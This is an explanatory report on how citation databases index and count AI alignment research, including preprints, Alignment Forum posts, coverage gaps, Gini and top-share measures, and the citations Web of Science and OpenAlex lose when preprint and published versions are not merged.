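# How citation databases count AI alignment research: preprints, blog posts and unpublished lab work

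## What does a citation database count, and what is it used to measure in alignment research?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and how to check that they do. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) has long chapters on learning from feedback and on assurance, which includes safety evaluations of finished models. Several kinds of organisation do this work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected AI safety papers from companies such as Anthropic and Meta, university groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI, nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

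Alignment research results appear in journal articles, conference papers, preprints (papers made public before or without formal peer review, usually on the server arXiv), posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum, and pages on company websites. Some stay in internal documents that only staff or chosen readers see. A single bibliography can mix these forms. Three consecutive references in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) are to an Alignment Forum post, a 2016 preprint called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and a repository that Anthropic keeps on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) based test questions on real AI safety documents, taking 53 from Anthropic's blog, 33 from Redwood Research's blog and 25 from the essays of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

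A citation database stores records of publications and the references between them. Whether it can include a blog post or an essay depends on how it builds those records.

### How a citation gets counted

OpenAlex, a free database run by a nonprofit, is a convenient example because it publishes its procedure. According to its *Works Overview*, the software starts with copies of a work, such as a preprint on arXiv, the journal version and a manuscript in a university repository. It joins copies that share an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code that a registration agency assigns to a document), and otherwise compares titles and author names. This produces one record per work, and a work with such a record is an indexed work.

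Next, the software obtains the work's reference list. OpenAlex's *Citations* explains that the list usually comes from the agency or index that supplied the record, such as Crossref, the largest source of DOIs for journal articles, or PubMed, the index of biomedical literature. For open-access works, the software can also read the PDF. It then tries to match each reference to a work already in the database, by DOI if there is one and otherwise by title, authors and similar details. Each match adds one to the cited work's total.

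OpenAlex may have a record for only one of the three entries above, though all three appear as references in the PDF. It harvests arXiv, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has a record that the reference can be matched to. A forum post or code repository has no record if it lacks a DOI and has no copy in a repository that OpenAlex harvests.

A citation can disappear from a database that has no record of the cited work. Web of Science and Scopus, the two main subscription databases, keep such a reference as a secondary entry, which a search for documents will not find. OpenAlex drops it, as Borrego and Urbano (2025) point out in *OpenAlex*. *The 'Big Three' of Scientific Information* (Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado, 2026) summarises a comparison by Culbert and colleagues of the same 16.8 million articles in all three databases. Web of Science held 725 million references, Scopus 727 million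 and OpenAlex 586 million. The number of references to indexed works was similar in all three, between 33 and 35 per article. Much of OpenAlex's shortfall was in theses, editorials and "grey literature", meaning reports and other material that appears outside commercial publishing.

A database also misses citations when it has no record of the citing work. If a forum post without a record cites ten papers, none of those citations are counted. Citations are also lost when the record exists but its reference list is empty. Borrego and Urbano found in November 2025 that 64% of OpenAlex's standard records, about 173.5 million, had no references. Many of those documents may cite nothing, but the manual for the statistics language R lists nine references, and its OpenAlex record has none.

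Last, the match can fail even when both records exist. Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time* reports a test of its older and newer matching methods on 2,000 references that publishers had deposited as plain text without DOIs. The older method found about 87% of the true links and the newer one about 95%, and at least 98% of the links each method made were correct. Borrego and Urbano describe an article for which OpenAlex had picked up five of the nine references. One of the missing four was a monograph that already had its own OpenAlex record.

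For alignment research, missing records matter more than failed matches. Going by Crossref's figures, imperfect matching misses perhaps one in ten or twenty citations to a work among the references that arrive as plain text, while a work without a record has none of its citations counted. Databases can also count citations that no article contains. Borrego and Urbano describe an investigation of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9% of the references in the Crossref data did not appear in the articles. Someone had secretly added them, and databases that draw on this data counted them.

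### Four ways of deciding what gets a record

Web of Science, which Clarivate owns, descends from an index that began in 1963 with 613 journals. Its editors evaluate whole journals rather than individual papers. Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* sets out 24 criteria of quality and 4 of impact. Editors consider a journal further only if it has a registered serial number, a publisher with a physical address and a public commitment to peer review or editorial oversight. A journal that meets the quality criteria enters a secondary index, and one that also meets the impact criteria, which rest mainly on citations, can enter one of the main indexes. One impact criterion is that most of the journal's authors should already have a visible publication history in Web of Science, which puts a young field that developed elsewhere at a disadvantage. Clarivate evaluates conference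 proceedings against a separate list of 26 quality criteria.

Scopus, launched by the publisher Elsevier in 2004, works on the same principle but uses an outside board of experts instead of in-house editors. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado report about 3,500 applications a year. Around 34% meet the minimum standards for review, and the board accepts about half of those, or roughly one application in six. Elsevier requires every journal to be peer reviewed, according to its *Content policy and selection* page. Scopus shows preprints from selected servers, but they do not add to its citation counts.

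OpenAlex, which dates from 2022, takes nearly the opposite approach. It started from a discontinued Microsoft catalogue and now collects from Crossref, PubMed, arXiv, the general-purpose repository Zenodo and thousands of other sources, according to OpenAlex's *How it's built*. OpenAlex's *Getting indexed* in effect advises researchers to put their work somewhere that OpenAlex already harvests. An independent researcher, someone with no post at a university or an AI company, can do that in an afternoon. This openness also lets bad material in as easily as good. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado report that OpenAlex included 36.5% of a sample of 400 journals from a catalogue of predatory titles, which charge authors fees and skip proper review.

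Google Scholar uses crawlers, programs that follow links around the web and fetch what they find. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* asks individual authors for little more than a PDF with the title in large type, the authors' names beneath it and a section headed "References" at the end. The site must also consist mainly of articles, reports, theses or their drafts, and news items and editorials don't qualify. Software then tries to identify the title and authors, and Google warns that a mistake can keep a paper out altogether. According to Google Scholar's *Publisher Support*, the database groups the versions of a work and pools their citations, which matters a good deal for preprints.

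These rules produce collections of very different sizes. A comparison chart from OpenAlex lists 92 million works for the core of Web of Science, 97 million for Scopus and 389 million for Google Scholar. OpenAlex had about 329 million at its latest count. A bigger collection doesn't guarantee good coverage of alignment research, since most of the extra records have nothing to do with AI, but the looser rules at least make it possible.

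### Why people count

Universities and funders use citations to compare people. Louis and Dubova (2026) note in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* that hiring and promotion rely increasingly on citation counts and on the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h works with at least h citations each. They add that funding agencies favour applicants with a record of results. Alignment organisations use these measures too. In the call for applications to its summer 2026 programme, MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety, reported more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an organisation-wide h-index of 37.

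Researchers also use citation counts to decide which works are central. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 influential papers, starting from four "seed" papers that its authors chose using their judgment and Google Scholar counts above 1,000. Two of the four, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, are Anthropic papers that appeared only as preprints. A study that started from the journals and proceedings in Web of Science would not have found a record of either, and would have described the field's core differently.

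Researchers also use citation counts to compare organisations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five AI companies with six American universities. In generative AI research as a whole, the companies had 119,845 citations to 1,527 papers and the universities had 78,858 citations to 3,578 papers. The researchers had to collect Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' websites because OpenAlex omits papers that appear only there.

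Many of these exercises are meant to help show whether a few people or organisations produce most of the impact. If they do, it matters a great deal whom a funder backs or a laboratory hires. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), an informal review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recommends asking what fraction of total output comes from the top 10% or top 1%, because the data rarely show which mathematical curve fits best.

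### Three tools for measuring concentration

The top share is the fraction of all citations that go to the most cited researchers. If five researchers have 0, 10, 10, 20 and 160 citations, the total is 200. The most cited researcher is one fifth of the group and has 160 of those citations, so the top share for that fifth is 80%.

The Gini coefficient takes in the whole list. It is 0 when everyone has the same number and approaches 1 when one person has everything. *Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources* gives a formula for it. Sort the counts from smallest to largest as x₁ to xₙ, and write μ for their mean:

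G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n² μ)

With five researchers the multipliers are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the mean is 40. The sum is 0 − 20 + 0 + 40 + 640 = 660, the denominator is 25 × 40 = 1,000, and G is 0.66. If one researcher had all 200 citations, G would be 0.8, the maximum for a group of five. The maximum rises towards 1 as the group grows, so using G to compare a tiny group with a large one is risky.

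High Gini coefficients (G) are normal in science. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, used Google Scholar to compare the citations of scientists within eight universities. At Princeton, the top 10% of scientists had 69% of the citations, and G was 0.80. That figure covers only people with at least 500 citations and counts only their citations above that threshold. When everyone with at least one citation was included, G was 0.885. G therefore depends on which scientists are included, and it can also depend on the database. *The illusion of academic visibility*, a study of legal scholars in small states, reports values from 0.56 to 0.85 across institutions and databases, some with wide margins of error.

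Neither measure reflects the total. If every researcher's citations doubled overnight, the top share and the Gini coefficient would stay exactly where they were.

Applying either one requires a rule for crediting work with several authors. Full counting gives each author the whole amount, while fractional counting divides it among them. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) gives the example of a publication with five authors and ten citations. Fractional counting gives each author two citations, while full counting gives each author ten, for a total of fifty. Strauss and colleagues apply fractional counting to organisations, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half the paper and half its citations.

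*Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) observes that switching counting methods changes the order of institutions in a ranking, yet many studies never justify their choice. Papers from AI companies can have dozens of authors. A paper with fifty authors and 5,000 citations would add 250,000 citations to a table of individual researchers under full counting, but only 5,000 under fractional counting.

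### A citation is not a reduction in risk

All of these numbers are based on authors listing someone else's work in a bibliography. A citation is evidence that another author used the work in some way, which could include building on a method, mentioning it as background or arguing that it fails. Citations don't measure how much safer any AI system became. An engineer can use a technique from a forum post to prevent a real failure without writing anything that cites it, and a technique cited in hundreds of papers can later turn out not to work.

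Citations can also accumulate for reasons unrelated to merit. 80,000 Hours points out that they could be very unequal even if scientific ability were not, for instance if everyone cites whichever paper already has the most citations. Louis and Dubova studied a related problem in 2,301 computer simulations, in which simulated scientists built theories from the data they had gathered and copied parts of the theories that seemed to fit best. Louis and Dubova separately measured how well each theory described the simulated world. The scientists consistently overrated their theories, and did so more when they had a stronger preference for apparent success. The simulations contain no citations, so they are relevant to them only by analogy. But alignment researchers are in a similar position when they judge methods for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

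OpenAlex publishes a score called "field-weighted citation impact", which divides a work's citations by the average for works of the same type, year and subfield. The word "impact" makes it easy to mistake the score for a measure of practical effect. A paper on a new safety technique with a score of 2.0 has had twice the average number of citations, whether or not the technique has made any system safer.

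## How much alignment research appears outside journals and conferences?

No complete list of alignment research exists, so nobody can say exactly how much of it appears outside journals and conferences. Several groups have built partial lists since 2020. In the best known, Alignment Forum posts outnumber arXiv papers three to one, but after one change to the list, papers outnumber posts by more than two to one. Much of the disagreement comes from how the people making each list defined the field.

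### Searching the databases

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) tried to measure the field with citation databases. They wrote search queries for eleven areas, including value alignment, interpretability (explaining how a model reaches its outputs), fairness and AI policy. They adjusted the queries in Scopus until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant, then ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. The search covered 1985 to 2019.

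Conference papers made up 47.71% of what they found and journal articles 39.89%. Most of the rest were reviews, books and book chapters, with only 2.83% under "other". (The published shares add up to 101%.) Taken at face value, these figures suggest that almost no alignment research appears outside formal publishing.

That result mostly reflects the method. Juric and colleagues tuned their queries for Scopus, which has no records of forum posts. Checking that 90% of results are relevant also keeps irrelevant papers out, but it doesn't show how many relevant ones the search missed. They warned that a considerable amount of interesting work never reaches a peer-reviewed outlet and appears at best as a preprint, and otherwise in blog posts and their comments.

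They also included a very wide range of papers. *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most papers on technical safety of any journal, with 249. "Fuzzy systems" appeared as a keyword 929 times and "genetic algorithms" 738 times. Interpretability contributed more of the growth than any other area, and much of that work probably concerned ordinary prediction software in fields like medicine and transport. Such a large list can still contain little of what alignment researchers read.

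### A list built by hand

In 2020 Riedel and Deibel released a database of research on the safety of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. It included only works that addressed this problem in substance and were meant for other researchers, not the general public. Riedel and Deibel started from organisations instead of keywords. They picked 17 with an explicit interest in the subject, including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and asked them to fill in missing papers.

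They aimed for near-complete coverage only of conventionally formatted research that these organisations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. They did not try to be complete for the other 570 or so items, which were older works, works from other organisations and less conventional formats such as blog posts.

Riedel and Deibel's database held 358 web items, including 161 forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. If the database's total of roughly 930 items includes all 358, web content made up about 38% of it. That percentage is a poor estimate of the share across the field because Riedel and Deibel had no systematic procedure for choosing web items. They left web content out of their statistics.

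Riedel and Deibel excluded blog posts from their analysis, which made one of their findings hard to interpret. The number of technical safety papers fell between 2019 and 2020, including at the four largest contributors, while work on governance and forecasting did not fall. They had no convincing explanation. The pandemic might have slowed research, or researchers might have moved to blog posts. The bibliography they used might also have lacked recent papers, since staff often take a while to report their work to the organisation that keeps it.

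They dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal published it. For instance, they counted *Cheating Death in Damascus* as a 2020 paper, although it had been available since at least 2017. This rule moves older work into recent years, so it would tend to hide a fall in 2020 rather than create one.

### 2,138 posts and 707 papers

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) made the first large attempt to collect papers and informal writing together. They began with Riedel and Deibel's arXiv papers and added others from bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading. They also downloaded every Alignment Forum post except event announcements, along with the contents of blogs they judged relevant.

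| Type of source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and other websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries of articles | 420 |
| Reports and articles not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

The wiki entries, transcripts and summaries mostly describe research written up elsewhere. Without them, 4,566 items remain. Alignment Forum posts make up 47% of these, blogs and websites 29%, arXiv papers 15% and other reports 8%, so about three quarters are posts or web pages.

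Kirchner and colleagues counted whole sites without excluding anything, so the 1,326 blog items include 479 pages from MIRI's website and 278 from Qualia Computing, a blog largely about consciousness. They also note that authors often cross-post or announce blog posts and reports on the Alignment Forum, so some work appears in the table twice.

The table has no row for journal or conference papers. Many arXiv papers also appear in a journal or at a conference, and the researchers did not separate those from papers that stayed preprints. Their data therefore show how much work is on forums and blogs, but the total outside journals and conferences also includes an unknown number of preprints.

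The main analysis covered only Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers. Their combined output rose from fewer than 20 items a year to more than 400 between 2017 and 2022. Forum posts usually had one author and almost always fewer than five, while a few arXiv papers had more than 60. Part of that difference arose because not all forum users could list several authors until 2019.

The researchers then sorted the items by topic. A language model turned each item's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar numbers. For forum posts without an abstract, the researchers used the opening paragraphs. A clustering algorithm divided the items into five groups, and the researchers chose a name for each group based on its most prolific authors and most common words.

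"Alignment foundations" covers attempts to clarify basic concepts, and "value alignment" covers how to learn human preferences and keep AI systems from acting against them. "Agent alignment" covers systems that act in an environment, such as robots or game players, and "tool alignment" covers systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. The last column below shows the combined output of each topic's five most prolific authors as a share of all items in the topic. Items that several of them wrote together are counted once for each author, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

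| Topic | Items | Where it tends to appear | Top five authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Alignment Forum | 45% |
| Value alignment | 670 | Alignment Forum | 25% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | arXiv | 13% |
| Agent alignment | 567 | arXiv | 29% |
| AI governance | 383 | Alignment Forum | 18% |

Theory appeared mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A database that covers arXiv but not the forum would therefore miss much more of the theory than of the applied work, making theory look like a smaller part of the field than it is.

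A few researchers also produced an unusually large share of the work on alignment foundations. Stuart Armstrong had 154 of the topic's 988 items. Kirchner and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated a Gini coefficient for each topic from the number of items per researcher. These figures are based on how much people wrote and don't show whether anyone cited it.

The topic sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of posts and papers in the main analysis. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It is too small to change the broad pattern, but it is a reason not to rely on exact percentages within a topic.

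### Moving the boundary

The number of arXiv papers in the dataset dropped sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their collection had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to find more. They used the 707 alignment papers as positive examples and 1,679 other arXiv papers that those papers had cited as negative examples.

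They set aside a fifth of these papers for testing, and on those the classifier's AUC was 0.75. This means that, given a random alignment paper and a random paper from the other group, the classifier had a 75% chance of scoring the alignment paper higher. Guessing would give 50%.

They then applied it to every paper in arXiv's section for artificial intelligence and kept those with a score above 75%. This produced 4,621 papers, more than six times the number in the original collection. The effect on the forum's share of forum posts and arXiv papers together is large:

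Before: 2,138 / (2,138 + 707) = 75%

After: 2,138 / (2,138 + 707 + 4,621) = 29%

The second calculation may count some papers twice. Most alignment papers on arXiv are in the section the classifier searched, so many of the original 707 could be among the 4,621. If all of them are, the total falls to 6,759 and the forum's share rises by three percentage points, to 32%.

False positives could matter much more. The researchers trained the classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers those papers cite, which is a different task from picking them out of everything that AI researchers write. They also tested it on 1,000 quantum physics papers, which it reliably rejected, but these are very easy to tell apart from work on AI. They chose the 75% cutoff after looking at individual papers and the scores of forum posts, and did not publish what proportion of the 4,621 a human reader would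 accept. If only half of them were alignment research, the forum's share would be 41%.

It is also unclear which forum posts should count as alignment research. Kirchner and colleagues also collected more than 28,000 LessWrong posts, but used them as a comparison group and counted none as alignment research. If one in twenty of these were alignment research missing from the Alignment Forum, including them would add about 1,400 posts and raise the forum share from 29% to 40%, even with all 4,621 extra papers included.

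In all of these figures, a post counts the same as a paper. Some forum posts are longer and more careful than a typical conference paper, and others are a few paragraphs about a new idea. A researcher might also split a single argument across ten posts. If a post counts as a quarter of a paper, the forum's share is 43% before the classifier's additions and 9% after them. There is no correct weight. Counting each item once is reasonable for estimating how many works lack a record in a citation database, but much less reasonable for estimating how much research those works contain.

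With the classifier's additions, the number of arXiv papers grew about as fast as the number of forum posts, so the drop in the original collection was probably due to missing papers. Missing papers may also explain some of the fall that Riedel and Deibel found, since one collection grew out of the other. The classifier's results don't rule out a real fall at their 17 organisations, because it picked up papers from anyone, not only those organisations.

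### Lists from 2025 and 2026

According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), a post on LessWrong, no core subject accounted for more than 30% of the site's posts in 2021, but AI posts rose sharply from April 2022 while posts on most other subjects held steady. Kirchner and colleagues downloaded the posts for their analysis on 21 March 2022, so their count doesn't include this increase.

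Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the most useful recent list that includes both papers and posts. It is the third in an annual series and covers the year to 30 November 2025. The reviewers collected arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post under "AI", and links from newsletters, conferences and Twitter.

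The review's *Methodology* page puts the number of candidate links at about 3,300. A language model filtered and sorted them, and the reviewers then went through the remaining links by hand. They kept about 800, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. (The same page also has an apparently older pair of figures, with about 700 kept out of more than 2,000.)

Most of the increase from 300 to 800 links is probably not due to growth in the field. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links into 360. The reviewers acknowledge that they searched more thoroughly this time. The totals are a poor measure of the field's growth, but they illustrate how much a less thorough search can miss.

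Arb Research does not publish a breakdown by venue. The data include a link for each item, so someone could sort the items by website after removing duplicates. *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, appears twice under the same heading, once with its authors' forum names and once with fuller names. Other items appear under several headings because the reviewers arranged the list by research agenda. A simple tally of links would count some works more than once and could assign the same work to two venues.

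The list also contains errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, reported that the titles of all three of its listed outputs were invented, although the links led to real work. Invented titles would have little effect on a count of venues, which depends on the links, but anyone who searched for those titles in a citation database would wrongly conclude that it had no record of the work.

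A larger list from 2026 has the opposite bias. A newcomer to the field used Anthropic's model Claude to find and read AI safety papers written since 2020, and announced the result on LessWrong. The list began with about 350 papers from Claude's own searches and existing lists. Collecting every paper that cited at least three of these gave about 8,000 candidates. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety, and the database has since grown to nearly 4,000 entries.

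The database's creator says that this method under-represents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv record. It also favours work related to the starting papers. An essay that cites only other forum posts would never become a candidate, however many people had read it. The database did not even include papers from *Distill*, an online journal that published influential research on interpretability. The creator is now trying to add forum posts and blogs.

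This database contains nearly 4,000 papers from more than five years of very rapid growth, whereas Kirchner and colleagues' classifier had already picked out 4,621 from a single section of arXiv by 2022. A separate tally of only three machine-learning conferences found 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026. The Claude-read list certainly misses papers, and the classifier could include papers from before 2020. But the simplest explanation for the classifier's higher count is that it accepted many papers that a stricter reader would reject. If so, the forum's share at the time was higher than 29%.

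No one has published a matching count of forum research for 2025 or 2026. As a very rough comparison, the 2,138 posts counted up to March 2022 would make up 35% of the combined total with the 4,000 papers in the newer database. Including more than four years of later posts would raise that share and including papers missing from the database would lower it, but nobody has measured either effect.

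### How wide the range is

If each item counts as one work, the Alignment Forum's share of the combined total for early 2022 is between 29% and 75%. The 75% figure applies to a narrow definition of the field, based on bibliographies that alignment researchers keep for each other. The 29% figure includes everything the classifier found. A share of 40% or more seems more likely than 29%, because there are signs that the classifier included too much.

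The proportion outside journals and conferences must be higher than the forum's share, because some arXiv papers never reach either. If half of the classifier's additions are genuine, the forum has 41% of the items. If one in seven of the arXiv papers also remained a preprint, about half of all items would be outside journals and conferences, even before counting blogs. So it is reasonable to think that at least half of the items were outside them in 2022. It is harder to say whether that is still true, because both papers and posts have multiplied since.

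Some research is missing from all of these lists. Kirchner and colleagues note that alignment researchers also exchange ideas through semi-public manuscripts, informal talks and instant messages, but they could collect only what someone had posted or recorded. Arb Research leaves out most private Google documents and Discord discussions, and says it mainly captures work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. Comments under forum posts sometimes contain a proof or a serious objection, but none of the counts treats a comment as a separate work. The lists also omit results that organisations keep private. MIRI, for example, had decided by 2020 not to publish most of its research.

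## What happens to citations of a preprint?

Suppose a research group posts an alignment paper on arXiv. In the first year 40 works cite it, 30 of them published in journals or conference proceedings and 10 that exist only as preprints. A conference then publishes the paper, and in the second year another 60 works cite it. Forty of these cite the conference version, and 20 still cite the arXiv version because their authors read it there or reused an old bibliography entry. In both groups, a quarter of the citing works exist only as preprints.

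The paper now has 100 citations, but few databases would show that total. The table assumes that every database covers the conference and all the published papers that cite the work, and that the matching software makes no mistakes.

| Database | After a year on arXiv | When the conference publishes it | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science, main indexes | No record | New record, 0 citations | 30 |
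| Web of Science, Preprint Citation Index | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Scopus | On author profiles, no citations | New record, 0 citations | 30 |
| OpenAlex | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Google Scholar | 40 | 40 | 100 |

### Scopus and Web of Science

Elsevier began adding preprints to Scopus in 2021. It started with arXiv and three other servers and added SSRN that September, according to *Scopus Expands to include SSRN Preprints* (2021). According to Elsevier's help page *What are preprints?*, a preprint appears only on the profile of an author who already has a peer-reviewed publication in Scopus, and only if it dates from 2017 or later. A researcher who has written only preprints therefore has none of them listed.

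Scopus doesn't count citations to or from preprints, and it doesn't link a preprint to its published version. In the example, it therefore counts only the 30 published papers that cite the conference version.

Clarivate launched the Preprint Citation Index in 2023, with nearly two million preprints from arXiv and four other servers. Clarivate's *The Preprint Citation Index* describes it as a standalone database, which searches of the whole platform exclude unless the user turns it on. Each preprint's record links to the published version if there is one. Users can also click a link under a published paper's citation count to see the preprints that cite it, but the count doesn't include those preprints.

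The new index has its own citation counts. These cover references from one preprint to another, and Web of Science does not add them to the published version's total, as Donner (2026) explains in *Open, but Uncounted*. In the example, the index has 15 citations of the arXiv version from other preprints. Another 45 citations of it, from published papers, are not included in either count.

Elsevier keeps the two versions apart because their contents are not identical. How much they differ seems to depend on the field. Donner cites a study that compared arXiv and bioRxiv preprints with their published versions and found the vast majority largely indistinguishable. But Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, cite a study of medical preprints in which nearly half differed from the final version in title, data or conclusions.

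The differences between a preprint and its published version matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to trust a result, but less for measuring influence, since an author who cites the arXiv version has still used the work. Version merging, which combines the citations to both versions into one count, is therefore the better policy for most studies of who has influenced a field.

### 1.12 million uncounted citations

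Donner used an October 2024 copy of Web of Science's main journal and proceedings indexes to measure how many citations the database loses by keeping preprint and published versions separate. Donner first collected the references that Web of Science had not linked to any indexed work. He kept those that named one of ten preprint platforms, such as arXiv or SSRN, or had "preprint", "working paper" or "discussion paper" in the source field. About 4.4 million references remained, including 2.8 million to arXiv.

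Donner then looked for a published version of each preprint in Web of Science. A match required the same author name, a preprint year no later than the publication year and nearly identical titles. Donner compared titles with two standard measures of similarity and required high scores on both. One, Levenshtein similarity, depends on how many single-character changes are needed to turn one title into the other. A 60-character title could have about seven changed letters and still pass, but a paper that gained a long subtitle before publication would fail.

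About a quarter of the references passed, which gave 1,121,172 uncounted citations to 393,705 papers, or 2.8 per paper. The same papers had 18.9 million counted citations, so Web of Science had missed between 5% and 6% of the combined total.

Some papers lost far more citations than the average. About 56,000 of the papers, or 14%, had more uncounted citations than counted ones. These papers averaged 1.0 counted citation and 3.6 uncounted ones, so the official total left out more than three quarters of their citations.

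Donner warns that all these figures are lower limits. The matching rules were strict enough to produce almost no false matches, but they rejected an unknown number of true ones. The study also doesn't cover papers that remained preprints. Some of the 3.3 million unmatched references must cite such papers, and Web of Science has no published record to add those citations to.

Of the uncounted citations, 29% came in the year the preprint appeared and another 34% came the following year. Only about 6% came five or more years later. Papers that attract most of their citations early therefore tend to lose a larger share than papers that keep attracting them for a decade. This puts work on particular AI models at a disadvantage, because it can go out of date quickly.

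The problem also varies by field. Of the particle physics papers published from 2020 to 2023, 15.4% had at least one uncounted preprint citation, compared with 13.4% in statistics, 12.1% in mathematics and about 9% in economics. Donner names computer science as another badly affected field but gives no percentage. Most of the ten papers with the largest numbers of uncounted citations are about machine learning. Six of them appear below, with the uncounted share calculated from Donner's figures.

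| Paper | Uncounted | Counted | Uncounted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BERT* | 10,666 | 28,357 | 27% |
| *RoBERTa* | 4,842 | 2,901 | 63% |
| *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* | 3,063 | 94,907 | 3% |
| *Attention Is All You Need* | 2,938 | 52,971 | 5% |
| *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | 1,614 | 3,531 | 31% |
| *Segment Anything* | 970 | 385 | 72% |

The share of citations missing from the official counts ranges from 3% to 72% across papers, which is enough variation to change their order. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3, has 3,531 citations in the official counts, compared with 2,901 for *RoBERTa*. Including the uncounted citations puts *RoBERTa* ahead by 7,743 to 5,145.

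*RoBERTa* is an odd case, because most researchers know it only as an arXiv preprint and Donner doesn't name the venue of the record with 2,901 citations. The pattern holds without it, since *Segment Anything* lost an even larger share. None of the six is an alignment paper. But alignment researchers who work on language models also post their papers on arXiv and cite each other in the same way, so some of their papers have probably had similar losses.

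### When OpenAlex merges the wrong things

OpenAlex merges versions of a paper and can match them by arXiv or PubMed identifier as well as by DOI, according to OpenAlex's *Locations*. If the versions are matched, the paper in the example keeps its 40 early citations when the conference publishes it, and later citations to either version go to the same record.

Matching preprints to journal versions by identifier alone would miss many pairs. Miura and Sakata found that the preprint servers' own data linked only 46.5% of arXiv preprints to a journal version. When they also looked for published papers with the same first author and a similar title, the figure rose to 69.6%. Their test for similar titles was much looser than Donner's, so some of the extra pairs may be wrong. Still, authors clearly often fail to update their preprint's record after publication.

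OpenAlex sometimes fails to merge copies of the same paper. Borrego and Urbano found a *Nature* article with two records, one with 66,550 citations and the other with 3,729. The journal's website gave 3,473, so the larger total was probably wrong. *Issue Report* (Nathan, 2026), a post on an OpenAlex forum, describes a journal article that appeared as a preprint with two citations. The article had 20 in Web of Science, 23 in Scopus and 27 in Google Scholar.

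*Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design behind modern language models, had a 2025 publication date in OpenAlex. Srivatsa (2025), in *Older works referencing newer works*, asked why a 2020 article cited a work dated 2025, and other forum users traced the error. The paper had appeared without a DOI in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. People later uploaded copies to a Chinese preprint server, which registered eight DOIs for them. OpenAlex had attached one of these DOIs to the original paper, along with the upload's date and document type.

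In December 2025, OpenAlex had fewer than 7,000 citations for this paper, while Google Scholar had more than 200,000. Web of Science, which leaves out citations to the preprint, had already counted almost 53,000 by October 2024. OpenAlex includes more kinds of document, but that doesn't guarantee a higher or more accurate count for any particular paper.

This error matters for alignment because many technical alignment papers appear at the same conferences. The software has less information to identify a NeurIPS paper without a DOI, and it can take the wrong details from a stray copy elsewhere. Forum users noticed the error with the transformer paper because that paper is famous, but someone checking an alignment paper with 80 citations might never notice that half were missing.

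### Did OpenAlex lose a quarter of arXiv's computer science papers?

A preprint can also be missing from OpenAlex. Miura (2025) reported on the same forum in November that OpenAlex had no record of about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers, 37% of its quantitative biology papers and 74% of its astrophysics papers, while coverage of most other preprint servers exceeded 98%. The missing papers were mostly from 2007 to 2021, when much of the early technical work on alignment was done.

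Miura suggested that the gap might exist because arXiv did not assign DOIs to its preprints until about 2022. This is plausible because OpenAlex relies heavily on DOIs to find and match works. But it can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAlex already had more than 1.2 million arXiv records from before 2022. Another possible cause is a fault in reading arXiv's newer identifiers, since the gap begins in the year arXiv changed their format.

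In July 2026 Miura and Sakata reported matching 97.4% of 2.63 million arXiv preprints to OpenAlex records. They do not mention the earlier estimate, which had 74% of astrophysics missing. The two results are too far apart to have come from the same data matched in the same way.

The dates don't clearly show that OpenAlex had filled the gap by the time Miura and Sakata did their count. They used a copy of OpenAlex from 1 May but don't state the year. They expected it to include most updates up to the end of 2024, which suggests May 2025, six months before the forum post. In that case, either OpenAlex lost records during 2025 or the two counts used different matching methods. If the copy was from May 2026, it is more likely that OpenAlex filled the gap.

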